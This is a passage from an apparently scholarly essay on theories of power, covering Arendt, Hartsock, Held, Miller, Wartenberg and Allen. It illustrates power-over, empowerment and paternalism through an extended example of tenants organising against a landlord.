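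A definition of power can reasonably allow that a mistaken group has it, since a group may act together well while being quite wrong about the world. But Arendt also admired this kind of power, so it matters whether she could say what had gone wrong. In *The Human Condition* she wrote that people create power only where they use words to disclose realities and not to hide their intentions. That excludes deliberate deceit, but nobody in this case is deceiving anybody. In *On Violence* she allowed that organised misinformation could shape people's opinions, but denied that advertising, television or any other psychological means could manipulate them in a free society. Her confidence was rash, and even if she was right, her claim does not help with errors that nobody caused deliberately.

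Her idea of plurality offers a better reply. People who see the roof from different positions are likely to correct one another. The couple on the top floor could have shown the others where the flashing had come loose. A group therefore has good reason to include the people its decision will affect, and to make it safe for them to disagree. This does not guarantee a sound conclusion, and Habermas could say that it includes much of what he was asking for.

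Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, argues that Habermas's reading of Arendt rests on several fundamental misunderstandings. Habermas makes power depend on people reaching agreement through free discussion, whereas Arendt, in *The Human Condition*, holds that promises do much to keep people together. The tenants can keep a promise to strike in June even if they still disagree about whether the landlord is greedy or short of money.

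### Whether a power that vanishes can be a capacity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether power as Arendt describes it can be an ability, as she says it is. People normally have an ability whether or not they are using it, but power in her account vanishes when people disperse.

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt wrote that power exists only in its "actualization", which suggests that people have it only while they exercise it. But in the next paragraph she called it a potential, and then added that power is also what keeps people together after the moment of action has passed.

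Most of this becomes consistent if we ask who has the ability. A string quartet is still able to play Beethoven while its four members are asleep in different cities. If they break up, nobody has that ability any more, although each of them plays as well as before, because the ability belonged to the quartet. So "disperse" in Arendt's sentence should mean ceasing to be a group, not just going home. Her power is a capacity, but it can vanish suddenly because the group that has it can break up. People also have to use it to keep it, just as a quartet that never rehearses will eventually be unable to play.

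This reading fits well with Parietti, who regards Arendt as the key to the concept of power. He argues that power is a condition under which people can do certain things, not a thing we could observe. The reading does not fit Arendt's statement that power exists only in its actualization. Taken literally, that would mean the strikers lose their power between one rent day and the next. It is better to give up that statement than the rest of her theory.

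Arendt and Lukes still differ about tenants who have never met. Lukes would allow that they have power if they could overcome the difficulty of coordinating. Arendt thought that gathering gives people only the possibility of power, which they may or may not realise. On her view, the tenants are like someone who could learn Greek, rather than someone who knows Greek but happens to be silent, and they have no power until they have learned to act together. To find out how much power the tenants in a building have, she would look for meetings and for promises they have kept, while Lukes would also want to know what they would do if the rent doubled.

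### Why feminists found an ally

Arendt was not a feminist, and her picture of politics looks unpromising for feminism. In *The Human Condition* she described how the Greeks separated the city from the household. Citizens met in the city as equals and neither ruled nor obeyed. The necessities of life were dealt with in the household, where women bore the children and the male head ruled his family and slaves, by force if need be. His freedom in the city depended on other people's work at home. Arendt was not recommending slavery, but she regretted that modern societies had turned housekeeping into a public matter. Many feminists of the following decades wanted to make housework, childcare and violence in the home public matters.

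They could nevertheless use her definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many feminists have argued that the usual conception of power, as power-over, is itself a product of male domination. Arendt offered an alternative, and because it did not come from the women's movement, nobody could dismiss it as invented for the movement's convenience. Nancy Hartsock counted her among the forerunners of a different understanding of power. The definition also suited people with little money and few public offices, since under it they can create power by meeting, talking and making promises. And because Arendt's groups consist of people who differ, feminists could use her account to think about common action among women who did not share one experience or identity. Amy Allen later drew on it for her account of solidarity.

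These uses do not require her division between city and household. She wrote that a space of appearance arises wherever people are together in speech and action, which could include a kitchen. The tenants' meeting is about a roof, which is a household matter, yet they do everything there that she describes as political action. Her account of the Greek household also helps her critics, because it shows that citizens could meet as equals only while others did the work at home. Similarly, a tenant whose husband can go to the meeting only because she stays upstairs with the children has no part in the power that people form there.

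## Hartsock: why power came to be seen as domination

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock (1943–2015) tried to explain why so many scholars define power as power-over. She thought the definition came from the scholars' position in society, and that women's work suggested a better one. She began *Money, Sex, and Power* (1983) by asking how men's domination of women arises and persists, and whether it has distorted what people understand by domination (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Hartsock often used "domination" for any power-over, whether or not it was unjust.

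Her argument has six steps:

1. Every theory of power contains a picture of how people in a community are connected, even if the theorist never describes it.
2. Exchange theories in sociology, and the political science of Dahl and his colleagues, picture isolated people with opposed interests who meet as if in a market.
3. Society looks like this to people who live by buying and selling, so the picture reflects the position of one class.
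4. It also reflects the position of men, who learn to see other people as separate from themselves and as rivals.
5. Women do most of the work that keeps people alive, and this gives them more experience of connection with others.
6. Women who reflect on that work politically can come to see power as energy and competence.

Hartsock called the position they reach in the last step a feminist standpoint. She claimed that women's work and position, once women reflect on them politically, can reveal social relations that a dominant position hides. She restated her view of power in a 1996 essay, "Community/Sexuality/Gender", again tying ideas of power to ideas of community.

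### Power as a price

Peter Blau, one of the sociologists Hartsock criticised, explained power as the result of an unequal trade. If a man regularly supplies something other people need, they can offer him something he needs in return, find another supplier, force him to provide it, or do without. If they can do none of these, they have to obey him. For example, a tenant in a city with no vacant flats cannot move, force the landlord to do anything, or do without a home, so she does not complain when the roof leaks.

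This explains her silence quite well. But it starts with the landlord already owning the building and the tenant needing a flat, and it makes his power look like something she gives him in return for a service. Hartsock thought such theories made domination look legitimate. She described the community they depict as "instrumental, fragile, and false". People belong to it for what they can get, so they have a reason to leave whenever somebody offers them more.

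Hartsock's criticism fits Dahl's view of American politics better than it fits his definition of power. Dahl was a pluralist who thought many groups compete for influence and none wins every time, much as no firm controls a competitive market. But he measured power by how far one person changes what another does. That measure applies equally to a mother who gets her son to eat his carrots and a policeman directing traffic, and it does not require the two people's interests to conflict.

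Hartsock thought that Bachrach and Baratz, though they criticised Dahl, still thought in terms of a market. Under their conditions for a power relationship, the threatened party complies because it would lose more than it gained by defying the threat, so it weighs the threat much as a shopper weighs a price.

### What each position makes visible

For her third step Hartsock relied on Marx, who described a capitalist and a worker agreeing on a wage. In the market they meet as equals, and either can refuse. When they leave for the factory, the capitalist walks in front and the worker follows, and it becomes obvious who gives the orders. Someone who mainly buys and sells can go on believing that the two are equals, but the worker spends his day taking orders. Similarly, a landlord knows his tenants mostly through their signatures and monthly payments, while the tenants know where the roof leaks.

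Hartsock added a third person to Marx's scene, a woman who walks behind the worker carrying the groceries, a baby and the diapers. Marx took for granted that women would do the housework. Hartsock pointed out that many women work for wages as men do, but society also defines their lives by what they produce at home for others to use. Socialist feminists have since developed this point into social reproduction theory. They argue that employers can hire workers only because somebody, usually a woman and usually unpaid, has raised and still feeds them.

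Suppose one of the tenants looks after her neighbours' children after school and takes soup to the man on the third floor when he is ill. She knows who has savings, who has been evicted before, and who trusts whom. The tenants will need this knowledge if they want to organise a strike, and the landlord can't get it from his rent book. The case supports only a modest form of Hartsock's fifth step, because the woman knows more than the landlord about how the tenants depend on one another, but he probably knows more about the mortgage and the price of slate.

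The fourth step is harder to defend. Hartsock drew on Nancy Chodorow's psychoanalytic theory that a boy becomes masculine by separating himself from his mother, whereas a girl can identify with her. On this account, men grow up more inclined to see other people as separate and opposed to them. Hartsock also looked at Homer's warriors, who win honour by defeating other men, and at Athens, where she thought citizens carried the same rivalry into politics. She called this an "agonal" model of community, from the Greek word for a contest. But Chodorow was trying to explain how children develop in families where the mother does nearly all the childcare, and her theory gives only weak support to a claim about how political scientists define power. Hartsock could have dropped the psychology and still argued from the division of labour, since a man who has never cooked a meal or nursed a child is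 likely to overlook what that work involves.

### What women wrote about power

As further evidence, Hartsock noted that women who wrote about power had tended to stress capacity. She discussed Arendt, who defined power as acting in concert, and Pitkin, who traced the word to verbs meaning to be able. The British philosopher Dorothy Emmet had argued in the 1950s that domination is only one of several kinds of power, which also include creative energy. The historian and peace researcher Berenice Carroll had found that a 1933 Webster's dictionary defined "power" first as the ability to act and did not list control or domination among the synonyms. Hartsock cautiously concluded that women's experience of connection might help people reach a more liberating understanding of power.

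Four writers are too few to establish a tendency, and Hartsock chose them because they illustrated one. Follett would have been a fifth example, but other women defined power differently. The legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon called the difference between the sexes a difference between power and powerlessness. The philosopher Marilyn Frye described total power as unconditional access to another person. Men have defined power as capacity too. Hobbes did, although he pictured people as rivals who would fight if no ruler stopped them. So did the sociologist Talcott Parsons, whom Hartsock placed among the market theorists because he compared power to money. He defined power as a society's capacity to get people to meet obligations that serve collective goals.

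Hobbes and Parsons are also a problem for the first step of the argument. Hobbes imagined a community of competitors and Parsons a community in broad agreement, yet both treated power as a capacity. Hartsock could answer that Hobbes's competitors want power mainly to get ahead of one another, so for them power is a capacity to win. That is fair, but it means that a theorist's picture of community influences which abilities he cares about without determining whether he defines power as an ability.

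Testing whether women write about power differently would require selecting many authors without knowing their definitions in advance, then comparing the women with men of the same period and discipline. Even a clear difference would not show that women's work had caused it. Arendt took her concept of power from political traditions made mostly by men, and she thought that housework belonged outside politics. Pitkin and Carroll both published in 1972, soon after Arendt's *On Violence*, so their definitions may not be independent of hers.

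### Whether the origin of a definition matters

Even if powerful men invented the definition of power as power-over, it could still be a good definition. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief simply because of where it came from. Likewise, nobody should accept Hartsock's own proposal, that power is energy and competence, merely because the idea came from women.

We can still use the origin of a definition to decide where to look for mistakes. Suppose a city's landlords write the official definition of a habitable flat, and it correctly lists walls, locks and heating. A tenant who learns who wrote it has good reason to check whether it also covers leaks. If it doesn't, she can object to the omission, and her objection would be just as strong if tenants had written the definition.

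We can check the definition of power in the same way. It leaves out the power of six neighbours to carry a boiler downstairs together, and we can see this gap without knowing who wrote the definition. Hartsock's history may explain why so many people missed it for so long.

Lukes made the related claim in 2005 that ideas about power can help to maintain a power structure or help people to challenge it. This is a reason to consider a definition's effects as well as its accuracy. The political theorist Mark Haugaard would judge a concept of power by whether it serves its user's purpose. By that standard, power-over may be the right concept for studying evictions even if it is the wrong one for organising tenants.

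### Whether women have one standpoint

Hartsock knew that women's lives differ. In 1983 she wrote, with some reluctance, that she would set aside differences of race and class to look for what women have in common. She compared this to Marx's simplification of society into two classes, and admitted that it could make lesbians and women of color invisible. She also contributed to Swerdlow and Lessinger's *Class, Race, and Sex* (1983), as did Bonnie Thornton Dill, a sociologist who had studied Black women in domestic service.

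Those domestic workers show what is wrong with the simplification. For much of the twentieth century, many Black women in the United States earned their living by cooking for white families and raising their children, often while somebody else looked after their own. This was the work that was supposed to teach women about connection, but they usually took orders from another woman, who could dismiss them. A simplified model is acceptable if the facts it omits would only add detail, but here they change the conclusion, because one woman learned about connection from the same work through which another learned about power-over.

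Black feminists had been making the general point for years. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, wrote that systems of oppression interlock. Its members opposed sexism among Black men but also fought racism alongside them, so they could not treat men simply as opponents. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later showed that when courts deal with race and sex separately, "race" in practice comes to mean the situation of Black men and "sex" that of white women, so courts overlook what happens to Black women. Hartsock's theory has the same weakness because it derives one standpoint from the sexual division of labour, although neither the Collective nor Crenshaw was criticising her in particular.

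The postcolonial theorist Chandra Talpade Mohanty raised a further difficulty in her 1984 essay "Under Western Eyes". She objected to Western feminists who assumed that women already form a group with the same interests, whatever their class or country, and who then presented women in poor countries as uniformly powerless. But she praised Maria Mies's research on lace makers in the Indian town of Narsapur, because Mies examined how one industry exploited particular women and how they resisted. On this view, researchers have to find out case by case what a kind of work teaches people.

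Hartsock's main reply was that a woman has to achieve a standpoint, and doesn't have one just because she is a woman or even because she does the housework. The dominant group has arranged everyone's life to fit its picture of society, so that picture is more than a mistake. A tenant has to behave like a customer to get a flat at all, so she naturally thinks of herself as one. Hartsock thought people need both theory and the education that comes from trying to change their situation in order to see further. For example, the ten tenants may learn more about their landlord by attempting a strike than they did in ten years of paying rent.

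The philosopher Johanna Oksala gives this reply some independent support. She accepts that people's experience already reflects the power relations they live under, but she thinks there is always a gap between what people live through and the words they have for it, and that they can use this gap to criticise those words.

The reply answers the complaint that many women do not think as Hartsock says they should, but it weakens her other evidence. If women have to reach the standpoint through feminist politics, then Arendt, who was not a feminist, cannot have been writing from it, and her definition of power shows at most that the raw material for the standpoint existed. Hartsock also risks arguing in a circle. Some women have gone into politics to defend the traditional family and others to change it, and the two groups have learned quite different lessons. Hartsock needs a reason to prefer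 the feminists' lessons other than the fact that they came from feminist politics.

In *The Feminist Standpoint Revisited* (1998), she conceded part of the objection. She wrote that by copying Marx's two-class model she had repeated its fault and failed to see important forms of domination. She now wanted to speak of standpoints in the plural. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins had already developed a Black feminist standpoint, drawing partly on the experience of domestic workers who knew white families from the inside without ever belonging to them. The philosopher Naomi Zack sees a risk in going further, arguing that dividing women into ever smaller groups by race, class and sexuality leaves each group with its own feminism. If there are many standpoints, women will have to build any common understanding of power by talking to one another, which makes Hartsock's theory more like Arendt's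 than it was in 1983.

### The complaint against Foucault

In "Foucault on Power: A Theory for Women?" (1990), Hartsock argued that Foucault's theory of power was of too little use to dominated people. Foucault described power as a net running through all of society and recommended studying it from the bottom up, starting with small everyday practices. Hartsock objected that when everyone is caught in the same net, it becomes hard to say that some people dominate others. She also argued that starting from the bottom could make dominated people seem responsible for their own condition. And she found it suspicious that philosophers had begun to doubt whether people can direct their own actions just when women and colonised peoples were demanding to be treated as people who can.

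A Foucauldian study of the tenants' building might look at credit checks, inspection forms, and gossip about neighbours who pay late. It could explain well how a tenant comes to think of herself as a good or bad risk. Hartsock would ask how the study would help the tenants. After reading it, they would understand how these practices affect them, and they could refuse to fill in the forms. But they would not learn how ten people could run the building themselves, or why that would be better.

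Foucault's defenders have a partial answer. He held that wherever there is power there is also resistance, and late in his life he distinguished domination, in which one side has almost no freedom to act, from ordinary power relations, which people can reverse. This answers the charge that he could not distinguish those who dominate from those who are dominated, but it does not supply the missing goal, which he left out on purpose because he did not think it was his place to tell people what to aim for. Feminists continued to disagree about how useful he was to them. Hekman's *Feminist Interpretations of Michel Foucault* (1996) contains another essay by Hartsock, on postmodernism and political change, and one by Monique Deveaux on feminism and empowerment.

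Hartsock's own book, *Money, Sex, and Power*, has a milder version of the same fault. A reviewer in the journal *Atlantis* observed that it aimed to argue that a new analysis of power was needed, not to provide one. The phrase "energy and competence" indicates what such an analysis might be about, but it does not explain how ten people with energy and competence, like the tenants, come to have joint power. Follett and Arendt had at least tried to explain that.

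### Describing male domination

Hartsock's first question was how men come to dominate women, and nobody can answer it without the concept of power-over. When a wife needs her husband's permission to spend money, her main problem is that he can stop her, not that she lacks energy. If feminists stop using the term power-over because they consider it a masculine idea, they will lose the word that describes her situation most directly.

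Hartsock did not stop using the concept of power-over. Her position is consistent if the distortion lies in treating power-over as the whole of power, rather than in using the concept. But the label "masculine" makes this easy to forget. In *Ideas de poder en la teoría feminista*, De la Fuente Vázquez (2015) describes feminist writers of the 1970s and 1980s who went further and rejected the idea of power altogether, and so gave up the chance to analyse it in depth.

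Calling power-over masculine may also discourage women from using it when they need it. Frye thought women were already queasy about taking power. A rent strike gives tenants power over their landlord, and a woman who believes that such power is masculine may choose a polite request instead. Calling a female landlord's power masculine doesn't help her tenants either.

MacKinnon shows the opposite danger. She described male domination in great detail but concluded that female power was, socially speaking, a contradiction in terms. Critics such as Judith Butler and Wendy Brown objected that this turned women into helpless victims. MacKinnon can explain why a wife obeys her husband, but she has trouble explaining how women organised against marriages like hers. Hartsock can explain this more easily because she held that women had abilities all along.

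The political theorist Judith Squires, whose work de la Fuente Vázquez discusses, thinks it is not enough to redefine power as capacity instead of domination. She wants a single concept that covers both, because subordination and the ability to act occur together in the same lives. For example, a wife who has to ask permission to spend money may also know everyone in her building and be able to bring six of them out on strike. Amy Allen also criticised one-sided accounts of power.

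## Held: the power to make others more able

Follett and Arendt described people who create power together. The American philosopher Virginia Held (born 1929) was more interested in what one person can do for another who is much weaker. In *Feminist Morality* (1993) she argued that people who raise children have the power to make somebody else more able, a power that most political theorists have overlooked. Other writers call it transformative power.

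### The contract and the child

Held had laid the groundwork in her essay *Non-contractual Society* (1987), where she complained that contemporary society was "in the grip of contractual thinking". Theorists begin with independent individuals who care only about themselves, or at least take no interest in one another, and then show that such people would often benefit from making contracts. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau had explained government this way, and Held saw the same approach in economics since Adam Smith and in the work of her contemporaries John Rawls and Robert Nozick. According to The American Prospect (1990), postwar schools of thought as different as Marxism and neoclassical economics assumed that politics is about self-interest, power and competing interests.

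This picture fits a lease fairly well, but people can sign a lease only because someone fed them, taught them to talk and kept them safe when they were children. Held thought the relation between a child and a "mothering person", who could be a man, was at least as basic as a contract, and that theorists who started from contracts had left out women and children.

Held listed the differences between parenting and contractual relations in a chapter for the collection *Beyond Self-Interest*, which the blog post *Economic Man and Parenting* (2016) summarises. A child does not agree to be born to its parents, and they cannot cancel the arrangement afterwards. A tenant who loses her flat can rent a similar one, but giving a mother another child would not compensate her for losing her own. Parent and child can be equals in some important sense without having the same legal rights. Adults often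 do all they owe a stranger by leaving him alone, but a baby left alone will die. Privacy is different too, because parents and children normally make demands on each other all day.

A newborn cannot accept any terms, which is an objection to seeing child-rearing as a very long contract in which parents support the child now and the child supports them when they are old. Held cited the gerontologist Elaine Brody, who said that 80 to 90 percent of old people, in survey after survey, did not want to be a burden on their children. The objection about newborns is stronger, because what people want in old age is weak evidence about why they had children decades earlier.

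Held doubted that morality should rest on any single type of relation, and she did not want mothering to replace contracts everywhere. In *Rights and Goods* (1984), she had argued that law, economic life and the family call for different moral approaches.

### Why Held thought it a different kind of power

Held thought that a mothering person is trying to make the child responsible and independent, and concluded that this power is of a different sort from that of "a stronger sword or a dominant will". A mothering person also has a great deal of power in the sense of being able to make others submit, since she can pick the child up, lock the door and decide what there is for supper. Held thought that describing her power this way missed what she was trying to do for the child.

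The two kinds of power differ most clearly in what counts as success. A man with a sword succeeds when the other person does what he wants, and he is better off if his victim stays weak. A mother teaching her son to cross the road succeeds when he looks both ways on his own, not when he stops at the kerb because she is holding his hand. She needs him to become more capable, and force would not achieve this, because holding him in a chair does not make him understand what she tells him.

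While the boy is learning, a reminder from his mother may greatly raise the probability that he looks both ways. Once he has learned, he looks whether or not she reminds him, so by Dahl's measure her power over him in this respect is zero. She has lost that power, but the measure records only the loss, even though she has succeeded in teaching him.

Held said this insight came from women's experience as mothers and carers. Hartsock's critics objected that women's lives differ, and the same objection could be made to Held. But her distinction doesn't depend on who does the mothering, since a father who teaches his son to cross the road is also using his power to make someone else more able.

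### Miller on power that others gain from

The psychiatrist Jean Baker Miller defined power as "the capacity to produce a change", that is, to move anything from one point or state to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also thought that women may prefer power that adds to other people's power instead of reducing it.

The definition alone does not support that hope. A landlord who evicts a tenant produces a change in her life, and so does a hurricane. Miller (2003), in *Research & Action Report Fall/Winter 2003*, defined power-to more narrowly, as the ability to make a change "without restricting or forcing others". Her alternative to power-over was mutual empowerment, in which everyone in a relationship becomes more effective. She took the idea from her colleagues Judith Jordan and Jan Surrey, and thought it possible even between a parent and a child, a teacher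 and a student, or a therapist and a patient. These relationships are unequal, but the inequality should be temporary, and the stronger person should help the weaker one become an equal.

Miller denied that one person must lose power when another gains it, and for many abilities she was right. If a tenant who knows housing law teaches her neighbour to read a lease, both can read one. But the teacher loses some power over her neighbour, who no longer has to take her word for what the lease says. The landlord also loses if the neighbour discovers that he has been overcharging her. So Miller's claim holds for the two women's abilities, but not for the teacher's power over her neighbour or for the landlord. The teacher's loss also suggests why some helpers hold back, since a person who enjoys being needed will be needed less if she teaches well.

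### Wartenberg's reply

In *The Forms of Power* (1990), the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg accepted that transformative power exists and matters, but argued that it is still a type of power-over. It differs from domination because the stronger person is trying to empower the weaker one. The disagreement was friendly, and Wartenberg later edited *Rethinking Power*, a collection that included work by both Miller and Hartsock.

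Wartenberg regarded power-to and power-over as fundamentally different concepts, so Held could not answer him just by pointing out that mothering is an ability. Showing that a mother has power-to would not show that she lacks power-over.

Tanabe's *Social Power and Education* (1998) adapts Wartenberg's account to schools. On Tanabe's version, A has power over B to the extent that A controls B's social situation, meaning the courses of action open to B. A can do this by changing B's circumstances or how B understands and values them. A teacher has this power over her pupils whether she is kind or cruel. She rarely has to threaten them to get them to speak in turn, because they know that she will grade them. Her grades matter because university admissions staff rely on them, so her power depends on people outside the classroom. Grades also affect what pupils think of themselves, and a boy who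 believes he is "only a 'C' student" may never apply to a prestigious college.

Tanabe also described a mother who forces her sick child to take nasty medicine. Under Lukes's 1974 definition, she exercises no power because she is acting in the child's interests. Nicholas Burbules, an education theorist who had built on Lukes, suggested that the mother's and child's interests conflict only in the short term. Tanabe objected that giving the medicine would then be an exercise of power from one point of view but not the other. It is simpler to say that the mother has power over the child and uses it well.

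Wartenberg seems right about parents and most teachers. A mother who decides when her son goes to bed is directing what he does, which is what power-over means. But his account does not fit the tenant who explains a lease to her neighbour, because she controls nothing the neighbour needs and the neighbour can change the subject. To call this power over the neighbour, we would need a definition as broad as the philosopher Rainer Forst's. In his definition, which *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* examines, A has power if A can motivate B to think or do something that B otherwise would not have. But then every persuasive friend has power over us, and we need another word for the worrying kind of power that landlords have.

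Held therefore identified an ability, which is to help another person grow, and Wartenberg identified a relationship in which people often use it. The tenant with the lease has the ability without the relationship, a prison guard may have the relationship without the ability, and a mother usually has both. Held can still claim that the ability differs in kind from the power of a sword, but she cannot infer from this that the relationship is harmless.

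Admitting that help involves power has practical consequences. In *Power Transformers*, a response to Tanabe, Bingham (1998) asked why teachers would want to describe their own benevolence as power. He thought that doing so merely to feel less guilty about their power was a poor reason. A better one was that people resist power, so a teacher who calls her help power admits that her pupils may have grounds to resist it. The philosopher of education Applebaum asks what type of authority a feminist teacher should want, rather than rejecting authority altogether. According to a Vanderbilt University discussion of feminist teaching, the writer bell hooks was at first "deeply afraid" of using her authority in ways that would perpetuate domination, and only later saw that power had productive uses.

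### Three tests for a powerful helper

Wartenberg's distinction rests on the helper's aim, which is hard for anyone else to check. Tanabe conceded that people sometimes justify domination by claiming to know what is good for others, but he answered that somebody who isn't really trying to benefit the other person is not acting paternalistically. His answer excludes insincere helpers, but sincere ones can also do harm. None of these writers listed tests, but their arguments suggest three for any helper who is stronger than the person helped, whether a parent, a teacher or an AI assistant.

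One test is whether the person's new ability lasts without the helper. Tanabe distinguished paternalistic power, which protects people, from power that changes them so that they no longer need to be under anybody's power. He found the second idea in the feminist philosopher Eleanor Kuykendall, who called a nurturer's power "healing, creative, and transformative". If an adviser gets good results by writing all the tenants' letters to the landlord, but none of them can write such a letter after he moves away, he has protected them without making them more able. The test should compare what a person can do now with what she could have done without the help, since children learn a good deal whatever their parents do. Some people will always need help. A blind tenant who needs someone to read her post has not failed to grow, but she is in a weak position if only one person will do it.

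We can also ask whether the person can refuse the help or leave. This matters most to republicans, since they count unchecked power as domination however kindly its holder behaves. Gheaus points out in *Republican Families?* that children do not choose their relationship with their parents and cannot leave it. Parents can coerce and deceive them, and the state mostly does not intervene. By republican standards, then, even loving parents may dominate their children.

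Held's central example therefore fails this test, and no reform could make a two-year-old free to leave home. Where a person can't leave, the next best thing is for an outsider to monitor the helper. Philip Pettit, a leading republican philosopher, recommends a culture of children's rights and safeguards against abuse. Gheaus thinks such measures can reduce domination but not end it. She adds that ending it would be bad for children, because they need a closeness with their parents that proper checks would prevent.

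The remaining test is who decides what counts as growth. Bingham gave the example of Soweto, where twenty thousand schoolchildren marched on 16 June 1976 against a decree that half of secondary school teaching be in Afrikaans. Bingham observed that someone could call the decree benevolent, since many of the students' future employers would speak the language. That reading is generous to the apartheid government. Still, the case shows that people may have good reason to reject a useful and lasting ability, as these students did because Afrikaans stood for the system that oppressed them.

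His other example is harder, because few people now doubt that American schools should have been integrated. But hooks remembered that her teachers at all-black schools had a "messianic zeal" to transform their pupils' minds and connected their lessons to the struggle against racism. After integration she was bussed to white schools, where she found that the staff wanted obedience. She gained access to those schools but lost that kind of teaching, and the people who planned the change on her behalf may not have considered that loss.

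Miller's recollections suggest that sincere helpers may misjudge what another person needs because they have absorbed false images of that person's group. As a child in New York, she went to the cinema every Saturday and cheered when the cowboys killed Native Americans, whom the films portrayed as savages. She learned only later that white people had taken their land. She argued that dominant groups spread false images of the people below them and that nearly everyone absorbs these images without noticing.

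### Paternalism, bad parents and adults

If mothering is a model for power in general, then anybody who controls other people can claim to be bringing them up. Held's best reply is that a mothering person tries to make the child independent, so a government that supervises adults forever fails her standard. This is a good answer to somebody who openly intends to stay in charge, but it works less well against somebody who says every year that the people in his care are not quite ready. Against him, we need a deadline or a judge other than the helper. For example, a driving instructor cannot keep a competent pupil in lessons indefinitely, because the pupil can take the test with an examiner who earns nothing from the lessons.

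Parents who beat their children, or who keep a grown son helpless so that he will never move out, also raise a problem for Held. She could reply that mothering gives us a standard for judging parents, much as our idea of what doctors are for lets us call some of them bad doctors. This is a better reply than saying that such parents are not using the power she had in mind, which would make her claim true by definition and would not help the son. Since she also thought that law and the family need different approaches, she can consistently want courts and social workers to protect a child whose parents fall below the standard.

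Held's picture of a mother and child also leaves out the other adults. Gheaus describes a couple, Ada and Bob, in which Ada looks after the children and Bob earns the money. If they separate, Ada depends on Bob for income, and Bob depends on Ada for access to his children. A court can order him to share his pay and her to let him visit, but he may still choose a job that pays less, and she still has great influence over what the children think of him. So the work of helping her children grow leaves Ada open to domination by Bob and also gives her some power over him.

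The most serious objection to taking Held's idea outside the family is that most adults are not like children. Lotz attributes children's special vulnerability to their dependence on caregivers and their temporary lack of the capacities that would reduce it. An adult who lacks a skill can usually judge for herself whether she wants to learn it. The tenants may know little about housing law, but they would be right to resent a landlord who offered to help them mature. Employees have had some experience of such offers. Ciulla (1998) argues in *Leadership and the Problem of Bogus Empowerment* that many organisations make bogus promises of empowerment, and that this is one reason their employees are cynical.

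Held can reply that she never proposed treating everyone as a child, and that the independent adult of contract theory is partly a fiction, since adults fall ill, grow old and start jobs they do not yet know how to do. She later developed the wider theory in *The ethics of care* (2005). These replies defend the idea that strong people should try to make weaker ones more able, but they do not give the strong a parent's authority to decide for the weak. Held needs to add that a competent adult may refuse the help, a freedom that contract theorists have always valued.

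### A carer and a man who will not practise

Suppose the man on the third floor has had a stroke, and a carer comes every morning to dress him because he can no longer manage buttons. With three months' practice he could dress himself, but it would take forty minutes and tire him out. He would rather she dressed him in ten minutes, so that he has the energy for the tenants' meetings. If he is unhappy with her, the agency will send somebody else.

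If she dresses him, he decides for himself what matters and is free to dismiss her, but he can't get dressed on a morning when no carer comes. If she makes him practise, he gains a lasting ability, but she overrules him about what is worth learning. And if the agency tells all its carers to make him practise, he can't avoid it by asking for a different carer. Held's emphasis on independence seems to favour making him practise.

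That would be right for a boy of five, who may also prefer to have someone else do up his buttons but can't yet imagine needing this help at thirty. The man can imagine it, and he isn't refusing to become more able. He would rather spend his limited energy on something else. So he should decide which ability matters before we ask whether it will last. In his case, we would ask whether he could still get to the meetings if this carer left. A neighbour with a spare key or some shirts without buttons might be enough.

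His judgement could be mistaken. People are often despondent after a stroke, and he may have given up on dressing himself because he wrongly believes he will never manage it. The carer can tell him so, introduce him to another patient who has learned, or suggest that he try for a fortnight and stop if he hates it. She should not leave him half dressed until he agrees. He also has reason to find out what the agency stands to gain. If it receives a fixed sum for his care, it saves money when he learns to dress himself and may tell him too soon that he is ready, whereas if it charges for each visit, it may tell him too late.

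## Allen's three kinds of power

The carer who dresses the man on the third floor limits his choices in some ways and adds to them in others. The American philosopher Amy Allen argued in her article "Rethinking Power" (1998) that feminist theories of power could not account for such mixtures. She wrote that feminists treated power as either domination or empowerment, and that women's experience was too varied for either. She developed her alternative in *The Power of Feminist Theory* (1999). Wordtrade's *Social Power*, a page of book reviews, reproduces much of the chapter that contains her definitions.

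Allen quoted Lukes's remark that searching for a definition of power that suits every case is probably a mistake, and asked instead what feminists need the word for. They want to understand how men dominate women and how some women dominate other women, what power women have in spite of this, and how women can act together despite their differences.

### What one-sided accounts miss

Theories of power as domination, like MacKinnon's, have trouble explaining how women resist men, because in these theories men have the power and women do not. Allen noticed that theorists who think of women mainly as victims also overlook women who have power over other people, such as a woman who employs a cleaner and can dismiss her.

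Theories of power as empowerment have the opposite fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the example of Sarah Lucia Hoagland, who wrote of a "power-from-within" that can affect and transform people but does not control them. Suppose a woman in the tenants' building speaks well, knows her own mind and can keep accounts, but the lease and the bank account are in her husband's name. She has plenty of Hoagland's kind of power, but we can't explain why she is unable to leave him without mentioning what he controls.

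Allen thought the empowerment theorists were right but that their account was incomplete. She objected that they presented their kind of power as the opposite of power-over. She quoted Held's description of the mother who wants to empower her child and does not want power over him, and replied that it makes no sense to treat empowerment and power-over as opposites. She adopted Foucault's and the philosopher Judith Butler's idea that people become able to act through the same relations that subordinate them. For example, a girl brought up to be a good wife learns to run a household and manage money, but also learns to ask permission.

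The dispute also had a popular version in the 1990s, when writers such as Katie Roiphe and Naomi Wolf accused academic feminists of portraying women as victims. The forum post *Amy Allen, The Power of Feminist Theory* quotes a passage in which Allen put off the question of whether this was fair, but agreed that feminists needed an account of the power women have. The political theorist Mary Caputi later criticised these "power feminists" for reducing empowerment to individual choice and paying little attention to the options women can choose from. Allen's diagnosis is compatible with both Caputi's criticism and the earlier one of academic feminists.

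### The definitions

Allen defined power-over as the ability of one or more people to limit, "in a nontrivial way", what others can choose. She adapted this definition from Wartenberg, who had said that the powerful constrain others "strategically". She dropped that word because she thought men often constrain women's choices without meaning to, and sometimes while trying not to.

The word "nontrivial" excludes minor limits on another person's choices. If two people want chocolate and one eats the last brownie in the house, she has limited the other's choices, but hardly anyone would call this power. If the other person is starving, it may well be. Allen gave no general rule for what counts as nontrivial and said that it depends on the context.

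Her definition includes most of what Dahl's critics had wanted to add. The landlord constrains his tenants when he decides something, when he keeps the roof off the agenda, and when they anticipate his anger and say nothing, whether or not they recognise that this harms them. The definition also includes power he has because of property law and a shortage of flats, rather than anything he has done to these ten people.

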